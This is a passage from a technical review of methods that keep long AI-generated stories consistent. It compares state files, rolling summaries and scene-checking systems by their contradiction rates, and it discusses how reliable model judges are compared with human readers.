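| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The state file helped in every case except GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words, where it made no real difference because a summary can hold most of what matters at that length. Scores for writing quality, also from a model judge, differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 100,000-word story cost about the same with the state file ($1.32) as with summaries ($1.39), because the provider charged very little for the repeated input.

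Wan and Chen removed the state file itself only in stories of 20,000 words by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Version | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Kinds of error per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| No state file | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| No reading, searching or correcting of earlier chapters | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Rolling summary | 10.9 | 6.8 |

Looking back at the earlier text helped at least as much as the state file. On the stricter count, the state file without looking back (6.6) was hardly better than an ordinary summary (6.8). Wan and Chen still credit mainly the state file, partly because GPT-5.6 Luna improved even though it almost never searched. But Luna did reread earlier chapters, about 28 times per 100,000-word story.

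The state is also much longer than a summary. It grew to 18,500 words for one story of 110,700 words, while the summary for another story of similar length had 4,278 words near the end. Some of the gain may come from the extra length rather than the structure.

The list of unkept promises reduced abandoned plot threads less than one might expect. At 100,000 words, stories by GPT-5.6 Luna had 1.90 abandoned threads per 10,000 checked words with the state and 1.94 with summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved more, from 1.18 with summaries to 0.85 with the state. Its clearest gains were in facts that can be stated exactly in a character entry. At 100,000 words, appearance mismatches fell by half and name confusions by three quarters.

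Three pairs of stories show how the errors arise. In the version of Kaelen's story written with a rolling summary, the stone sang in chapters 2 and 3. Later summaries changed the singing to humming and stated that the stone had never sung for him. In chapter 8, the stone was then said to sing for the first time since an earlier event. The summary was 2,644 words long at that point, so it had room to mention the earlier singing.

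In a horror story about a videotape that affects people born after 1990, the characters' birth dates decide who may go near it, but those dates drifted across summaries. Dr Vale's birth date was 1961 in chapter 13, "approximately 1963" in a summary, and February 1963 by chapter 38.

The state file did worse in the third pair. The model called a bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Haldane in a later one, then recorded the new name in the file. It wrote every later chapter with the wrong name in the prompt. The model updates the file from the chapter it has just written, and no step checks new entries against the earlier text. The model could have fixed the name with the tool for correcting chapters, but the models used that tool only 0.1 to 2.3 times per story.

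### Checking each scene before accepting it

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds the missing check. It writes scene by scene and keeps fixed commitments, such as world rules and character traits, separate from a record of events so far. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change. If Mara is locked in a cellar, for example, she must escape before a scene can place her at the harbour. The system then checks the draft against the list, rewrites only the sentences that conflict with it, and adds the scene to the record only once it passes. It also applies the finding about entropy by checking passages more closely where the model was uncertain.

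The test used 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, three models and minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. The baselines were the same model writing the whole story directly and DOME, an earlier system that keeps a graph of facts about the story. The table gives errors per 10,000 words at the 12,000-word minimum.

| Model | Direct writing | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
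| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

ConWriter's error rates are 51% to 59% lower than those of direct writing, but they come from very few errors. With GPT-5.4-nano, errors fell from about two in 20 stories to one. With Qwen3.5-Plus, they fell from about eight to five, and ConWriter's stories were also a third longer, which lowers the rate further. Only the DeepSeek-V4-Flash result, a drop from about 16 errors to eight, provides much evidence of an improvement.

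DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores also show how much error densities depend on the judge. Writing directly, it scored 0.66 here, with o4-mini as the judge. In Wan and Chen's test, which used a stronger judge and the changed instructions, it scored 6.2 for stories of similar length, using the same count of kinds of error. The prompts also differed, but hardly enough to explain a ninefold gap.

### Summaries against the full text

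Researchers first studied running summaries as a way for models to read long books. *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of summarising books that were too long for the context windows of the time. One summarised each part and merged the results, and the other updated a single running summary from part to part. The running summaries were more detailed but less coherent. Most novels now fit in a large context window, but models also use running summaries as memory when they write.

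The best evidence on how relying on a summary affects consistency in long stories comes from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, which tests a memory system called NarraWorld. The system stores facts about the world separately from what each character believes, so a character can still act on an outdated belief. GPT-5 wrote 200 ConStory-Bench stories of about 8,800 words, in five to eight instalments. In one version the model had all the earlier text, and in another it had only the outline, a rolling summary, the preceding passage and the current request. The error density was 0.20 with the full text and 1.35 with the summary, nearly seven times as high. With NarraWorld's notes added, it was 0.185.

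Wan and Chen found no such effect at 10,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 9.2 contradictions per 10,000 words with rolling summaries and 9.3 when it wrote the whole story in one call, with all its earlier text in its context window. But the version with summaries also had a chapter outline, which the single-call version lacked, and its summaries had no word limit. The damage from a summary probably depends on its length and on how much of the plot the outline already specifies.

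A model that loses track of earlier text may still score almost as well for quality. NarraWorld's developers also had GPT-5 continue 168 unfinished stories. When it had neither the full text nor any notes, its average quality score fell only from 82.9 to 81.1 out of 100, while its score for continuity with the earlier text fell from 88.2 to 68.5.

Good notes help only if the relevant ones reach the model. Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (*Narrative World Model*, 2026) built a detailed record of five serialised books of 50 chapters each, then asked 272 questions about the plots, such as who knew a secret and when they learned it. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 29% correctly when a program pasted the record into the prompt up to a size limit, and 89% when the program searched the record for each question. On 12 public-domain books, the model scored 46% with pasting and 63% with searching. The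 experiment tested answering questions about stories, not writing new chapters, but the results fit the finding that NSTAgent does worse when it cannot look back.

### Human readers

Model judges gave almost all of these scores. Wan and Chen used no human readers, and their judge belongs to the same family as one of the two writing models. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) report in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* that model judges largely agree with people when ranking writing systems, but much less when rating a single story. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing two methods than for judging one manuscript.

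NarraWorld checked its main results with human readers, who found 0.095 errors per 10,000 words in stories written with its notes, 0.096 in those written with the full text, and 0.289 in those written with Graphiti, a general-purpose memory system. For stories of at least 40,000 words, the readers rated NarraWorld 84.5 out of 100 and the full text 80.1. The correlation between readers and the model judge was moderate, at 0.55.

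Other studies with human readers use extracts, which cannot reveal contradictions between distant chapters. For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated ten books by ten models from five passages of each. They rated coherence above 4 out of 5, but agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) also uses short excerpts to compare models blind with human writers, partly on the grounds that models could not yet sustain a long narrative. Because reading whole books takes so long, *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) uses existing ratings and reviews of 600 new novels from online readers.

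If professional writers overlook five out of six contradictions, a minor one such as a stray eye colour may do little harm. A contradiction in the birth dates in the videotape story matters more because the plot depends on them. Error density also doesn't measure everything that readers mind. Wan and Chen note that it misses repeated phrases and a style that grows flat.

### Sessions with a writer

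In all the story-writing tests above, the request stays the same. A novelist working with an agent rejects drafts, changes the plot and asks for a different tone, so the harness has to compact a long discussion as well as the prose. Conclusions about such sessions are inferences from other work.

The inference is strongest for factual contradictions. The experiments with rolling summaries show that these contradictions arise when a model writes from a summary. The summariser in Wan and Chen's test had instructions written for fiction, which told it to preserve relationships, the timeline and unresolved threads. A coding agent's summary, with headings such as progress and next steps, would probably lose more of the story.

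The evidence on whether models keep a character's voice is less direct. A request such as "keep her sentences short" is a standing instruction, and summaries often dropped such instructions in tests, but those tests used chats, research and programming. Old drafts left in the transcript should interfere with recall of the current one, though the evidence for this comes from lists of changing values, not chapters.

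A writer can avoid some of these risks by keeping the manuscript in a file and having the agent load all of it. A novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, which fits in a 200,000-token window. At $10 per million tokens, reading it costs $1.33, or 13 cents from the cache. In the NarraWorld tests, the full text did about as well as the best notes for stories of 8,800 words. For stories of at least 40,000 words, a model judge rated the full text higher than the notes on the coherence of the story's world but lower overall, at 85.0 out of 100 against 90.2. None of the papers above compares full text with notes at 100,000 words.
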